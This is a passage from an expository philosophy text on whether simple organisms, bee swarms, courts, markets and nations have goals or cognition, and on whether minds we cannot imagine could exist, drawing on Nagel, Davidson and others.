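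Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a conservative minimum because they count only the genes that changed. But the result depends heavily on which genes they count, even though what the worm did stays the same. If the ten genes had to come from all 138,026 sequences, the same calculation would give a K of about 38. With the 132 genes from the 2026 study, it gives about 8, though this is not simply a corrected value, because the two studies measured gene activity differently.

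### Is a random walk a fair baseline?

The worm calculation also assumes that a cell gets no feedback until it has all ten genes right, like someone opening a combination lock that gives no clue until every digit is correct. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, you could find the digits one at a time. Similarly, if each useful change made a cell slightly healthier, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes in one 30-hour round. If the other cells could then copy the best change, ten rounds would take 12.5 days. Trial and error would beat the worm, and K would be negative if that were the baseline. Nobody knows how much each change helps by itself, so a K of 21 may reflect the assumed difficulty of the problem more than anything the worm did.

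Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance as their baseline because it is neutral and doesn't make brains, or any particular kind of organism, the standard. This is an advantage for the wide view, but many simple things do much better than chance. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* discusses self-propelled, non-living "active materials", some of which follow gradients and avoid obstacles. A droplet that reached its target as quickly as the amoeba would have the same K.

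The baseline could instead be a simple rule, such as "keep going while the signal gets stronger". K would then measure how much an organism improves on basic feedback, and the amoeba might score close to zero. But someone has to choose the rule, and a rule that seems simple to an engineer might be hard for a cell to follow.

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as its baseline, and they think its main virtue is that using it forces researchers to state their assumptions. They also accept that K does not automatically measure cognition in their critics' sense, but they end by asking what would count as cognition if what they have measured does not. One possible answer is that they have measured efficiency at a single task. Intelligence also requires solving varied problems, and the slime mould has passed a wider range of tests than the worm's cells have.

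### Adams on information and meaning

Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that a thermostat's dial represents its target temperature, but he sets a much higher standard for cognition. In 2018 he argued that plants and bacteria process information but have no cognition, because cognition requires representations with *conceptual* content. Such representations present a thing in one way and not another, as when Searle's thirsty child wants water but not H2O. In Adams's view, sensing doesn't separate these ways of presenting a thing. Someone who senses that a room is getting warmer also senses the air's molecules moving faster, since that is what the warmth consists of, but she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking that the molecules are moving faster.

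Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, agrees that cognition requires states that are about something, but denies that they need conceptual content. Adams defends that requirement by appealing to what cognitive scientists study, and Sims replies that they study much more than concepts. For example, they study how a baseball player catches a high ball by running so that it stays in the same position in his field of view, without calculating where it will land. If Adams answers that this isn't cognition, he needs some other way to decide which of cognitive scientists' work counts before he can appeal to what they study.

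Sims proposes a continuum instead, based on how far into the future a state can guide behaviour. The slime mould that slows down before an expected cold spell would be near the bottom, and a person planning for retirement near the top. He adds that not everything an organism does is cognitive, even if every organism has some cognition. This makes the idea less empty, but the continuum still needs a clear lower limit.

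Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that planarian flatworms come close to meeting even Adams's standard. A planarian's cells maintain a pattern of voltages across its body. Researchers can change this pattern with a drug while the worm still has one head and looks normal. If they then cut the worm, the middle piece grows two heads, and its pieces continue to do so after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore stores what the cells will build after an injury that may never happen, rather than describing the worm's present body.

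This is better evidence of a representation than anything in the barium experiment. It shows a stored goal that differs from the present state and guides what happens next, which is the common feature Okasha was looking for in goal-directed things. But the pattern is more like a recipe than a belief. A cook may fail to follow a recipe, and a recipe may produce a bad soup, but it can't be false the way a map can. This experiment also doesn't show that the cells can represent the same thing in two different ways, as Adams requires.

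### Jaeger on problems nobody has defined

The biologist Johannes Jaeger denies that organisms and machines belong on one continuum. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), he and colleagues argue that an algorithm can solve only problems that someone has already defined. An organism first has to work out what matters in its surroundings, and they think it can do so because it maintains itself and has something to lose. They hold that no algorithm can fully capture this ability, which they attribute to every organism from bacteria to humans.

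K illustrates the first part of the argument. To calculate it, a researcher must first list the possible states and moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin defined the worm's problem as finding ten genes among 2,700, but the worm had no such list. They say that organisms can change their own problem spaces, for instance by removing a constraint, and treat this as typical of biological intelligence. However, K measures only how well an organism searches a space that someone has already described.

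Jaeger's stronger claim, that no algorithm could do what organisms do, is much harder to establish than the claim that present formulas leave something out. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) acknowledge that much of what cells do seems unlike the behaviour of machines, but they point out that physical and chemical events still cause it. They propose updating the idea of a machine. Even if Jaeger is right, his view does not support the narrow view, because it grants agency and cognition to bacteria while denying agency to machines.

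### Plants, and what would settle the dispute

People often confuse cognition with consciousness when they argue about plants. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), the botanist Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues argued that consciousness needs a brain of a certain complexity, which only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses seem to have. Even if they are right, a plant could remember something without being conscious. In their 2016 review, Baluška and Levin attribute cognition, but not human-like consciousness, to organisms without brains.

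Adams objects to plant cognition because, he argues, plants respond to their immediate surroundings in a fixed, inflexible way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply in *Are plants cognitive?* that plants behave like animals in many ways, so we can call them cognitive without using a metaphor. Part of this disagreement is factual. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate a breeze from a fan with light. After three days of training in a Y-shaped maze, the fan alone influenced which way they grew. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, analysed the results without knowing which training each plant had received, and did not find the effect. Further repeats could settle whether peas can learn in this way, however we define "cognition".

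The dispute over the conflicting salt results is also about facts, as is the question of whether planarian cells search for a solution to barium or already have one. But Adams can accept every result from the quinine bridge and still deny that slime moulds have cognition. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, describes the complaint that calling such organisms cognitive either misapplies the word or changes the subject.

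Biologists don't always need to agree on a definition before they study something. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* compares cognition with "development", which biologists have never agreed on how to define. They studied it anyway, and in the 1980s they found that very different animals share many of the genes that lay out the body. The discovery surprised them and raised the question of why animals with such similar genes look so different. Research on shared mechanisms of memory could make progress in the same way.

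Levin goes further and holds that extending a word is legitimate if it leads to new discoveries. His example is Newton, who used one idea of gravity for both falling objects and the moon. But usefulness alone is not enough, since physicists usefully say that quarks have "colour" without meaning that anyone could see it. Newton's extension was more than a figure of speech because the same law gave the right answers in both cases.

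When a slime mould chooses between a short and a long route to food, its choice depends on the ratio of the two lengths rather than the difference between them. Humans, birds and insects also judge many quantities by ratio. Different mechanisms can produce this pattern, so biologists still have to find out how a single cell compares two lengths.

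## Groups, markets and insect colonies as agents

A slime mould comparing two routes to food is a single cell that covers both. A honeybee swarm can choose the best of five nest sites without any bee having to compare even two. If the choice belongs to anything, it seems to belong to the swarm, just as the goal of rebuilding a head seemed to belong to a worm's cells as a group. Courts, companies and markets also raise the question of whether a choice can belong to a group, but their parts already have purposes of their own.

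### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they cluster nearby, usually on a branch. Several hundred scouts search for tree cavities. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which shows other scouts where the cavity is. They inspect it and may dance for it too.

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well this works on an island off Maine that has few trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They offered five swarms, each of about 7,500 bees, a choice of five nest boxes. Bees prefer a roomy cavity with a small entrance. All the boxes had equally small entrances, but one held 40 litres and the other four held only 15, a size bees will accept if they find nothing better. The swarms chose the large box in four of the five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do that well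 in only about one in 150 experiments like this. In the first trial, the swarm chose the large box even though scouts had found one of the small boxes nearly four hours earlier.

A scout returning from a better box makes more waggle runs, so she attracts more recruits, some of whom also dance. Suppose a large box and a small one each start with one scout, and with each round of dancing the number of visitors doubles at the large box and grows by half at the small one. After five rounds, the large box has 32 visitors and the small one has about 8.

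The swarm also has to stop deliberating. About an hour before take-off, scouts begin *piping*, a vibration that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, watched four swarms to find out whether piping starts when all the dancers agree or when enough scouts have gathered at one site. It started when about 10 to 15 scouts or more were at one nest box. In one swarm it started twice while the dances were almost evenly divided between two boxes. The scouts seem to respond to a *quorum*, a sufficient number at one site, rather than unanimity. For *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms* (2004), the same researchers put five identical boxes close together, which spread the scouts out and delayed the quorum at any one box. Piping and take-off came much later, as the quorum explanation predicts.

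The swarm passes the test for goal-directedness. While preparing the main experiment, Seeley and Buhrman waited until a swarm favoured one of two boxes and then enlarged that box's entrance. The scouts left and gathered at the other box, and within an hour the swarm took off towards it. A rule that mentions no goal, such as "it flies to the first box with 15 scouts", predicts the take-off once the scouts have gathered. An observer in the morning can't use that rule to predict which box the swarm will choose, but can usually do so by assuming that the swarm wants the best box.

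Each scout may have goals too, but none of them needs to want the best home for the swarm. She only needs to dance according to the quality of the box she has seen. This supports the weakest claim of the wide view without involving human minds. But choosing the best of five boxes is only about 2.3 bits of optimisation power, and it is only one kind of problem.

It is harder to say whether the swarm thinks. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that a group does not necessarily have a cognitive process of its own when its members pool their skills to solve a problem. The group's states would also need original meaning, rather than meaning supplied by an interpreter. The number of scouts at a box is a fairly good candidate for such a state, because it reflects how good the box is, it can mislead the swarm, and natural selection probably gave it this role.

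### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show that a human group's purpose cannot always be whatever most of its members want. In their example, which comes from legal scholars, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
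|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court would contradict itself if it adopted the majority view on every question. It would rule that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*. To be consistent on all three questions, the court must hold at least one view that most of its members reject. It can let the votes on the two premises decide the case and hold him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't, or it can find him not liable and deny a premise that two of the three accept.

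List and Pettit prove that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all statements alike can always combine consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

1. Take the statements "the contract was valid", "there was a breach" and "it is false that there was both a valid contract and a breach". Two judges accept each of them.
2. A rule that treats judges alike and statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three.
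3. If it accepts all three, the court contradicts itself.
4. If it rejects all three, the court holds that the contract was invalid, that there was no breach, and that there was both a valid contract and a breach. This is also a contradiction.

Groups can avoid the problem by giving something up. They can encourage members to agree, or put one person in charge and adopt that person's views. They can also decide some questions first and use the answers to settle the rest, but this can produce a policy that nobody supports. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could afford to lose the pay rise. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. If the group votes on each premise and follows the results,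 it will buy the device anyway.

The dilemma also arises when a group makes related decisions at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a simple vote count in September then decides whether to cut other spending, the party could end up with an inconsistent programme. To avoid this, it has to treat its earlier decisions as commitments and revise them when they conflict. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit conclude that some groups really are agents, over and above the people in them.

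*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that their main argument is invalid. A group may believe what few of its members believe, and its view on one question may depend on their views on others, but it does not follow that facts about the group are unpredictable from facts about its members. In the court example, anyone who knows how the judges voted on the premises and which procedure the court follows can work out the verdict. The judges' opinions about liability alone are not enough to predict it. A lawyer advising the defendant needs to know what the court holds, which makes the court a reasonable target for the intentional stance, although the votes and the procedure all come from human minds.

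### Do the members' intentions explain everything?

The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks grammar misleads us into believing in group agents. "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one, or that we built one together. In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, Ludwig says the second reading describes one event, the building of a boat, to which each of us contributed and nobody else did, so all the agents are individual people. Courts seem harder to explain this way, because in 1954 the US Supreme Court reversed an 1896 ruling, and no judge had taken part in both decisions. Ludwig answers that "the Supreme Court" refers to whoever belongs to it at the relevant time.

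Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, applies the same approach to a version of the discursive dilemma in which a panel convicts a defendant whom none of its three judges believes to be guilty. He distinguishes a judge's opinion about guilt from an official finding, which no judge can make alone. Before voting, each judge intends that the three of them will convict if each condition for guilt gets a majority. Once the votes are in, each intends the conviction while still doubting that the defendant is guilty, so the three judges' intentions are enough to explain what the court did.

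This account of the verdict is convincing, and it avoids creating too many agents. If acting together were enough to make a new agent, two people carrying a table would form a third agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes Searle's reluctance to accept so many agents. But List and Pettit can also deny that the pair is an agent, because it has no lasting set of judgments to keep consistent.

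Ludwig's conclusion is also limited. He argues that true statements about what groups do don't require group agents, and says he is not asking whether some groups are in fact agents. He even grants that if functionalism is true, a population organised to work like one person's brain would be an individual agent. His analysis of shared intention also applies only to groups whose members can intend to do something together. Scout bees, unlike judges, probably can't, so he has no similar way to explain the swarm's choice.

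In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert raises an objection that also applies to bees. He argues that, without independent evidence for a group's mental states, we should believe in them only if they explain something. Suppose we say that Microsoft offered Sally a job because it intends to develop a new operating system. The members of a committee voted to hire her, and someone sent her a letter. If their thoughts and actions fully explain the offer, we don't need to add an intention of Microsoft's to explain it.

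An obvious objection is that this reasoning would also eliminate Sally's mind, since her neurons fully explain what she does. Rupert answers that psychology finds patterns that would look like a jumble if described in terms of neurons, so we have reason to accept psychological states in addition to neural ones. Microsoft's intention would be a psychological state of the same kind as the committee members' intentions, and he sees no reason to add it when theirs are enough. Each of us also has evidence from our own case that individuals have minds.

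Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that Rupert's explanation is simpler. Microsoft's intention would be one more example of a kind of state that everyone already accepts. They acknowledge that the number of states an explanation proposes can still matter. When physicists proposed the neutrino to account for energy missing from a type of radioactive decay, it was reasonable to suppose that each decay released one neutrino and not a million. But a million neutrinos would have explained no more than one, whereas Microsoft's intention lets us predict, as a list of employees' intentions does not, that the project will probably continue even if the whole committee resigns.

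This defence helps the wide view less than it helps the view that companies have minds like ours. It works only if a group's states are of the same kind as an individual's, and Sprevak and Statham say that a theory that gave groups utterly alien states would not be a theory of group minds. *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (Rupert 2019) examines defenders of group minds who concede that group and individual states belong to different specific kinds. A swarm's states may well belong to a different specific kind from an individual's, but anyone who says so is adding a new kind of state and needs evidence for it.

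Rupert's best example is animals looking for food. If 80% of the food is in one place and 20% in another, about 80% of the animals go to the first place. A single great tit divides its own visits in roughly the same proportions, so although the group seems to have solved a problem, its behaviour is just the sum of what each bird would do alone. A swarm choosing among five boxes is different because a scout that has seen only one box cannot choose the best, and neither could a hundred such scouts if they never influenced one another. Rupert could still explain the choice as a series of individual dances, and he accepts that future evidence might show that some groups have cognitive states. For now, the swarm is a better case than Microsoft for a goal that appears only at the level of the group.

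### What a price knows

Unlike judges, who agree on a procedure and know that they are carrying it out together, people in a market need to agree only on individual trades. Yet the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that markets solve a problem no single mind could. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know a little about their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. A central planner could not collect all these facts in time to use them.

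Hayek's main example was tin. Suppose the world uses 100 tonnes a day and a mine closes, leaving 90. Buyers compete for the remaining tin, and the price rises until they want only 90 tonnes. Manufacturers with a cheap substitute switch to it, while those without one keep buying tin at the higher price. Demand for the substitute then raises its price, so its users economise too. Few of these people know that a mine has closed. They would have done the same if someone had found a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it significant that they don't need to know which happened.

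Much like the scouts' dances, the price combines many people's knowledge into something each of them can act on. But it is unclear what the market's goal would be. One candidate is a balance between supply and demand. Markets often return to such a balance after a disturbance, so they are goal-directed in the same weak sense as the ball in the bowl. But we can predict this just as well by saying that the price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer, so, as with the lectern, mentioning a goal adds nothing.

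Another candidate for the market's purpose is putting tin to its most valuable use. But value in a market is measured by how much someone will pay, so a rich collector of tin soldiers can outbid a poor village that needs tin cans. In Jonas's terms, a market serves many purposes but has none of its own. Hayek described the economic problem as serving the ends of individuals, who alone know how much each end matters to them.

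A market also has no practice of noticing and repairing conflicts among its own judgments, which is what made List and Pettit's groups look like agents. It does remove some inconsistencies. If tin costs more in London than in Singapore, traders buy it in Singapore and sell it in London until the gap nearly closes. They do this for profit, and closing the gap is a side effect. Scout bees don't need to aim at the swarm's result either, but their method exists because swarms that chose well left more descendants. Hayek thought people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and historians would have to determine whether it lasted because of its results. The wants and local knowledge in a market all belong to people, and only the way the market combines them doesn't depend on anyone's plan.

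### Is the United States conscious?

Some philosophers would go much further than attributing goals to groups. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical.

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, because their bodies and brains are much like ours.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behave much like us are conscious, even if their bodies are very different. Denying this would be prejudice in favour of Earth.
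3. Some of these aliens might have brains spread over detachable limbs that signal to one another, or heads full of insects that do the work of neurons. A conscious being therefore need not be in one piece, and its parts can be animals.
4. The United States is a physical thing with people as parts. It processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, monitors itself and issues reports about itself.
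5. If materialism is true, the United States is therefore probably conscious, with experiences distinct from those of its citizens.

Schwitzgebel wrote in *New Paper in Draft* (2012) that, instead of accepting the conclusion, one could reject materialism, look for a good reason to think the aliens are conscious but the country is not, or become more sceptical of this kind of metaphysics.

The comparison with the aliens is weakest where it relies on language. When the United States reports on its economy or criticises its own conduct, the words were written by people who understand them. Block made a similar point about his lookup table, whose clever remarks all came from its programmers. No single official could gather everything that goes into a national economic report, so the organisation does contribute something. But an alien's insects don't understand what it says, so its conversation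 is much better evidence that it has a mind of its own.

Kammerer (2015) offers materialists another argument in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*. He proposes that a group cannot be conscious if it contains conscious members related to the whole in a certain way. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this principle might not exclude every existing group and seems designed to avoid an unwelcome result. It also makes the group's consciousness depend on details inside its members. For example, if the insects in an alien's head became conscious without behaving any differently, it would be odd if that could make the alien lose consciousness.

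Kammerer's principle is about experience, so even if it is right, it does not rule out group purposes. The United States could pursue a goal for decades, through many changes of government, without having any experiences of its own. Its citizens would still be doing all the thinking that anyone has so far identified.

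## Reasoning about thinking we cannot imagine

Premise 4 of the argument for the wide view is that our failure to imagine a process from the inside is no evidence that it is not thought-like. For example, nobody can imagine being a swarm or a country, but according to the premise, this is no evidence that they can't think. The premise relies on a difference between imagining something and understanding it, which is easiest to see in geometry.

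### A thousand sides and a fourth dimension

In the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes compares a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He can picture the triangle's three lines. He understands just as well that the chiliagon has a thousand sides, but he cannot picture them in the same way. At best he gets a confused image, which would be the same for a figure with ten thousand sides. He can both understand and picture a pentagon, but he finds that picturing it takes a special effort of mind that understanding it does not.

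People can understand how two figures differ even when they cannot picture the difference. For example, nobody can picture the difference between the angles of a regular chiliagon, which has 1,000 sides, and those of a regular figure with 10,000 sides, but a schoolchild can calculate it. The angles of a figure with n sides add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees, so each angle is 998 × 180 ÷ 1,000 = 179.64 degrees in the chiliagon and 179.964 degrees in the other figure.

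The chiliagon merely has too many sides to picture, and anyone can imagine one of its corners. Four-dimensional space is harder, because it has an extra direction at right angles to length, width and height, and people cannot picture even one corner where all four directions meet. They can still calculate with it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the diagonal of a square with one-metre sides is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 metres. A cube adds another 1² under the root, which gives √3, or about 1.73 metres. A four-dimensional cube adds one more:

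Diagonal = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √4 = 2 metres

A thin two-metre pole would fit exactly into this box, although none of its edges is longer than one metre.

The same could be true of thinking. We might describe a way of thinking, work out its limits and predict its results, even if none of us could imagine thinking that way. AIXI, which weighs up every computable environment, is one such description. One limit is that any thinker, whether a person, Lewis's hydraulic Martian or a mind nobody has thought of, can use 20 yes-or-no answers to tell apart at most 2^20 (about a million) possibilities.

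The analogy could fail in several ways. Mathematicians stipulate what a four-dimensional cube is, so their description cannot leave out anything essential, but a description of a mind might omit what makes it a mind, since nobody stipulates what a mind is. The calculations also use ideas we already have, such as number and distance, whereas a strange mind might work with ideas we lack. Finally, Searle and others think experience matters a great deal to having thoughts, while it is irrelevant to being a chiliagon.

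These are good reasons not to treat the geometry as proof that strange minds exist or that we could describe one completely. But premise 4 claims much less, and the chiliagon is enough to support it. People understand many things they cannot picture, so being unable to picture something is a poor reason to deny that it exists.

### Simulation and theory

People predict what someone else will do in two main ways. One is *simulation*, in which they use their own minds as a model. To predict where a cook will look for salt, a guest imagines wanting salt in her kitchen, finds that he would try the cupboard beside the stove, and expects her to do the same. The other is to apply a *theory*, a set of general statements about how things of a certain kind behave. A guest who knows that people usually keep salt near the stove can make the same prediction without imagining anything.

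Simulation works only if the two minds respond to similar situations in similar ways. The guest feeds pretended wants and beliefs into the process he uses to make his own decisions, so the result is what *he* would do. He can correct for differences he knows about, for instance that the cook can't reach the top shelf, but each correction comes from a theory about the cook. The more the two minds differ, the more he has to rely on the theory. If he doesn't know about the differences, he will be confidently wrong. Few people who imagined themselves in an overcrowded colony of Wade's beetles would have predicted that the beetles would eat the young.

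People can use theories to reason about things that are nothing like them, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. But most of what people believe about minds comes from observing humans, and a rule such as "insults make people angry" is useless for predicting what a slime mould will do. A theory of an unfamiliar mind has to come from evidence about that mind, or from principles general enough to cover it.

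Dennett's intentional stance can combine the two methods. A chess player who assumes that a computer wants to win is using a theory. When she then looks for its best move, she has to use her own mind, which is a poor guide if the computer plays much better than she does.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

If a chess player could predict a computer's move in every position, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. A weaker player can't do this, yet she may be nearly certain that the computer will win. *Optimization* observes that Deep Blue's opponent would find it much easier to predict the result than the moves or the final position. Billiards is different, because predicting where the balls will stop normally means working out every collision along the way.

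The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess shows how little one needs to know to predict the winner. Ratings depend only on the results of games. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula gives that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points gives 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. The formula is the same for a child, a grandmaster and a program, and has no term for how they choose moves.

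The prediction depends on knowing what the program is trying to achieve and how well it has done against opponents of known strength. It also assumes that nothing important has changed since those games. We can infer little from a thousand wins about how the program would do on a larger board, or against children if its owner has set it to lose to them.

The rules of chess define winning, but an observer has to infer what an unfamiliar mind prefers. *Optimization* suggests doing this first, then using the inferred preferences to estimate how powerful the mind is, and testing both conclusions by predicting what will happen next. The observer might invent preferences to fit the behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. To prevent this, one reader thought it was enough to assume that preferences last longer than it takes to observe the thing several times. Another complained that people base their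 ideas of what an intelligent being should want on what they want themselves. Assuming only that preferences last avoids this problem too, since stable preferences need not be human ones, and a wrong guess about them will usually lead to failed predictions.

An observer can find evidence that a mind is judging better than she can. Suppose the program's moves look weak to her, so she expects it to win 30% of its games, but it wins 90%. If this keeps happening, the program is probably evaluating positions better than she is. According to *Optimization*, the main sign that an observer has underestimated a mind is that it regularly does better than she expects from its plans.

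### What it is like to be a bat

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gives the best-known argument that some minds are beyond our imagination. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own high-pitched shrieks. People imagine things by drawing on their own experience, which includes nothing like this. Someone can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but that tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

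Nagel thinks we can understand another being's experience only if we are similar enough to take up its point of view. Simulating another mind has the same limit. The problem can arise even between two people, and Nagel says he cannot imagine the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

Nagel's argument limits what we can know about a bat's experience, but not about its abilities. He says that bats can use echoes to judge distance, size, shape, movement and texture about as precisely as we can by sight. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from an object about 1.7 metres away (343 × 0.01 ÷ 2). Experimenters can measure the smallest difference in distance a bat notices, and Nagel sees no comparable obstacle to studying its nervous system. Similarly, a Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning as a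 physical event, though not how it looks to us.

Nagel also supports premise 4 directly. Martians might be unable to imagine human experience, but we know they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human. He calls denying the reality of what we can never describe "the crudest form of cognitive dissonance."

However, Nagel's argument starts from creatures that most people already believe to be conscious. He chose bats over wasps and flounders because people become less confident that a creature has experience the less closely it is related to us. The argument therefore gives us no way to tell whether a wasp has experience, let alone a swarm. And if Searle is right that the content of a thought depends on how things seem to the thinker, we also can't be sure exactly what a bat thinks, because we don't know how things seem to it.

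### Davidson against untranslatable thought

Nagel assumes that there could be facts about other minds that we can never grasp. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks a related assumption, that there could be a way of thinking we can never interpret. A *conceptual scheme* is a system of categories for making sense of experience. Some philosophers had suggested that different cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, have schemes so different that nobody can translate between them. Davidson argues that this suggestion makes no sense. As an objection to the possibility of thinking that is completely alien to us, his argument has three premises.

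1. Anything that has a conceptual scheme has a language.
2. If a scheme were completely different from ours, its sentences would be largely true, but we could not translate them.
3. We do not understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translation.

It follows that we cannot make sense of a completely alien conceptual scheme, so we have no grounds to call something thought if we could never interpret it.

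Premise 1 reflects Davidson's view that thought requires language, and the evidence from infants counts against that view. If some creatures think without language, the argument does not apply to them. Davidson is more convincing about complicated beliefs, because it is hard to see how we could tell that someone believes perseverance keeps honour bright if we could not translate anything she said.

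Davidson reaches premise 2 by elimination. Philosophers usually say that a scheme either organises or fits the world or experience. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in the world. If it picks out the same things we do, we can start translating it. Saying that a scheme fits all possible evidence adds nothing to saying that it is true. This leaves the idea of a language that is "largely true but not translatable".

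This leaves out what speakers use a language to do. Suppose one alien sees which of 1,000 boxes contains food and signals to another, which then opens the right box. If they do this three times in a row, with the food in a random box each time, the chance of succeeding by luck is one in a billion. We would have strong evidence of communication before translating a word. Davidson could fairly reply that we have begun to translate, because we know that the signals identify boxes. But we might never get much further, and the evidence of communication would be just as strong.

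For premise 3, Davidson relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for German has to imply a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for every German sentence. The second half of each statement translates the German sentence, so the test depends on translation. Davidson thinks the test expresses our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. But it is a test of theories of truth, so the sentences of a language we can't translate might still be true, even though we can't state such a theory for it.

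Davidson considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into their own language, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. That doubt is reasonable, but we could reduce it by testing our translations of Saturnian on other subjects.

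Davidson also rejects the milder idea that we could translate part of a language and find a radically different conceptual scheme in the rest. Suppose two friends see a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from his friend, rather than being mistaken about the boat. Interpreters always have to decide in this way whether a speaker has a different belief or means something different by a word. They cannot start unless they assume that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call *charity*. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

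But if interpreters have to assume agreement, they will find it wherever they succeed, so their successes are weak evidence that all thinkers agree with us. Davidson's conclusion also gives the narrow view little support, because he says it would be equally wrong to say that all speakers share one scheme. He argues that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same.

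The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On a common reading, he meant that understanding speech depends on sharing a way of life. Wittgenstein allows that the lion might talk without our understanding it, so the remark supports Davidson less than it seems to. Davidson thinks that if we could never understand the lion, we would have no reason to call its noises talk. The lion may also be a poor example, because it eats, sleeps and protects its young as we do, and we could probably begin to understand what it said about those things.

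### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that the reply starts from people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never grasp some things that other people understand. Nagel then imagines beings as far above us as we are above these people. Such beings might understand things we never could. If everyone had a mental age of nine, advanced mathematics would still be true, and a philosopher among them who said they could understand everything would be wrong.

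Nagel's reply makes Davidson's conclusion hard to believe, but it doesn't show where his argument goes wrong. Edward objects that Nagel only explains why we naturally think some things are beyond us, and never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Davidson could also point out that we know what the nine-year-olds are missing because we can state it in our own language, whereas we cannot state whatever we are missing ourselves.

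Edward offers an example that avoids this dispute. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player resigned. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show her on the board. She understands every word and every rule but will never be able to follow the explanation. A person's language can therefore express things she cannot understand. Superior beings might have thoughts that we could translate but not follow, and Davidson could accept this without changing his view of translation.

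The most useful reply for the wide view, which does not need untranslatable thoughts, is that some thinking may be too large for us to hold in mind even if we can understand each part. A chess program may choose a move by comparing millions of positions. We can describe each position and check each step, but nobody can hold the whole calculation in mind. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2018) gives an extreme example, the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. With about 10^24 grains, there are roughly 5 × 10^47 distances. No human could think of them all, although any one is easy to state.

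Hofweber distinguishes such cases from truths that would be beyond us even with unlimited time and memory. His test is whether a being who knew the truth and had mastered our language could ever communicate it to us. He compares us to a honeybee, which can represent where nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and suggests that aliens might find us limited in the same way. But he thinks we have good, though not conclusive, reason to reject an assumption behind his arguments for such truths. If that assumption is false, no truth is beyond us in this way.

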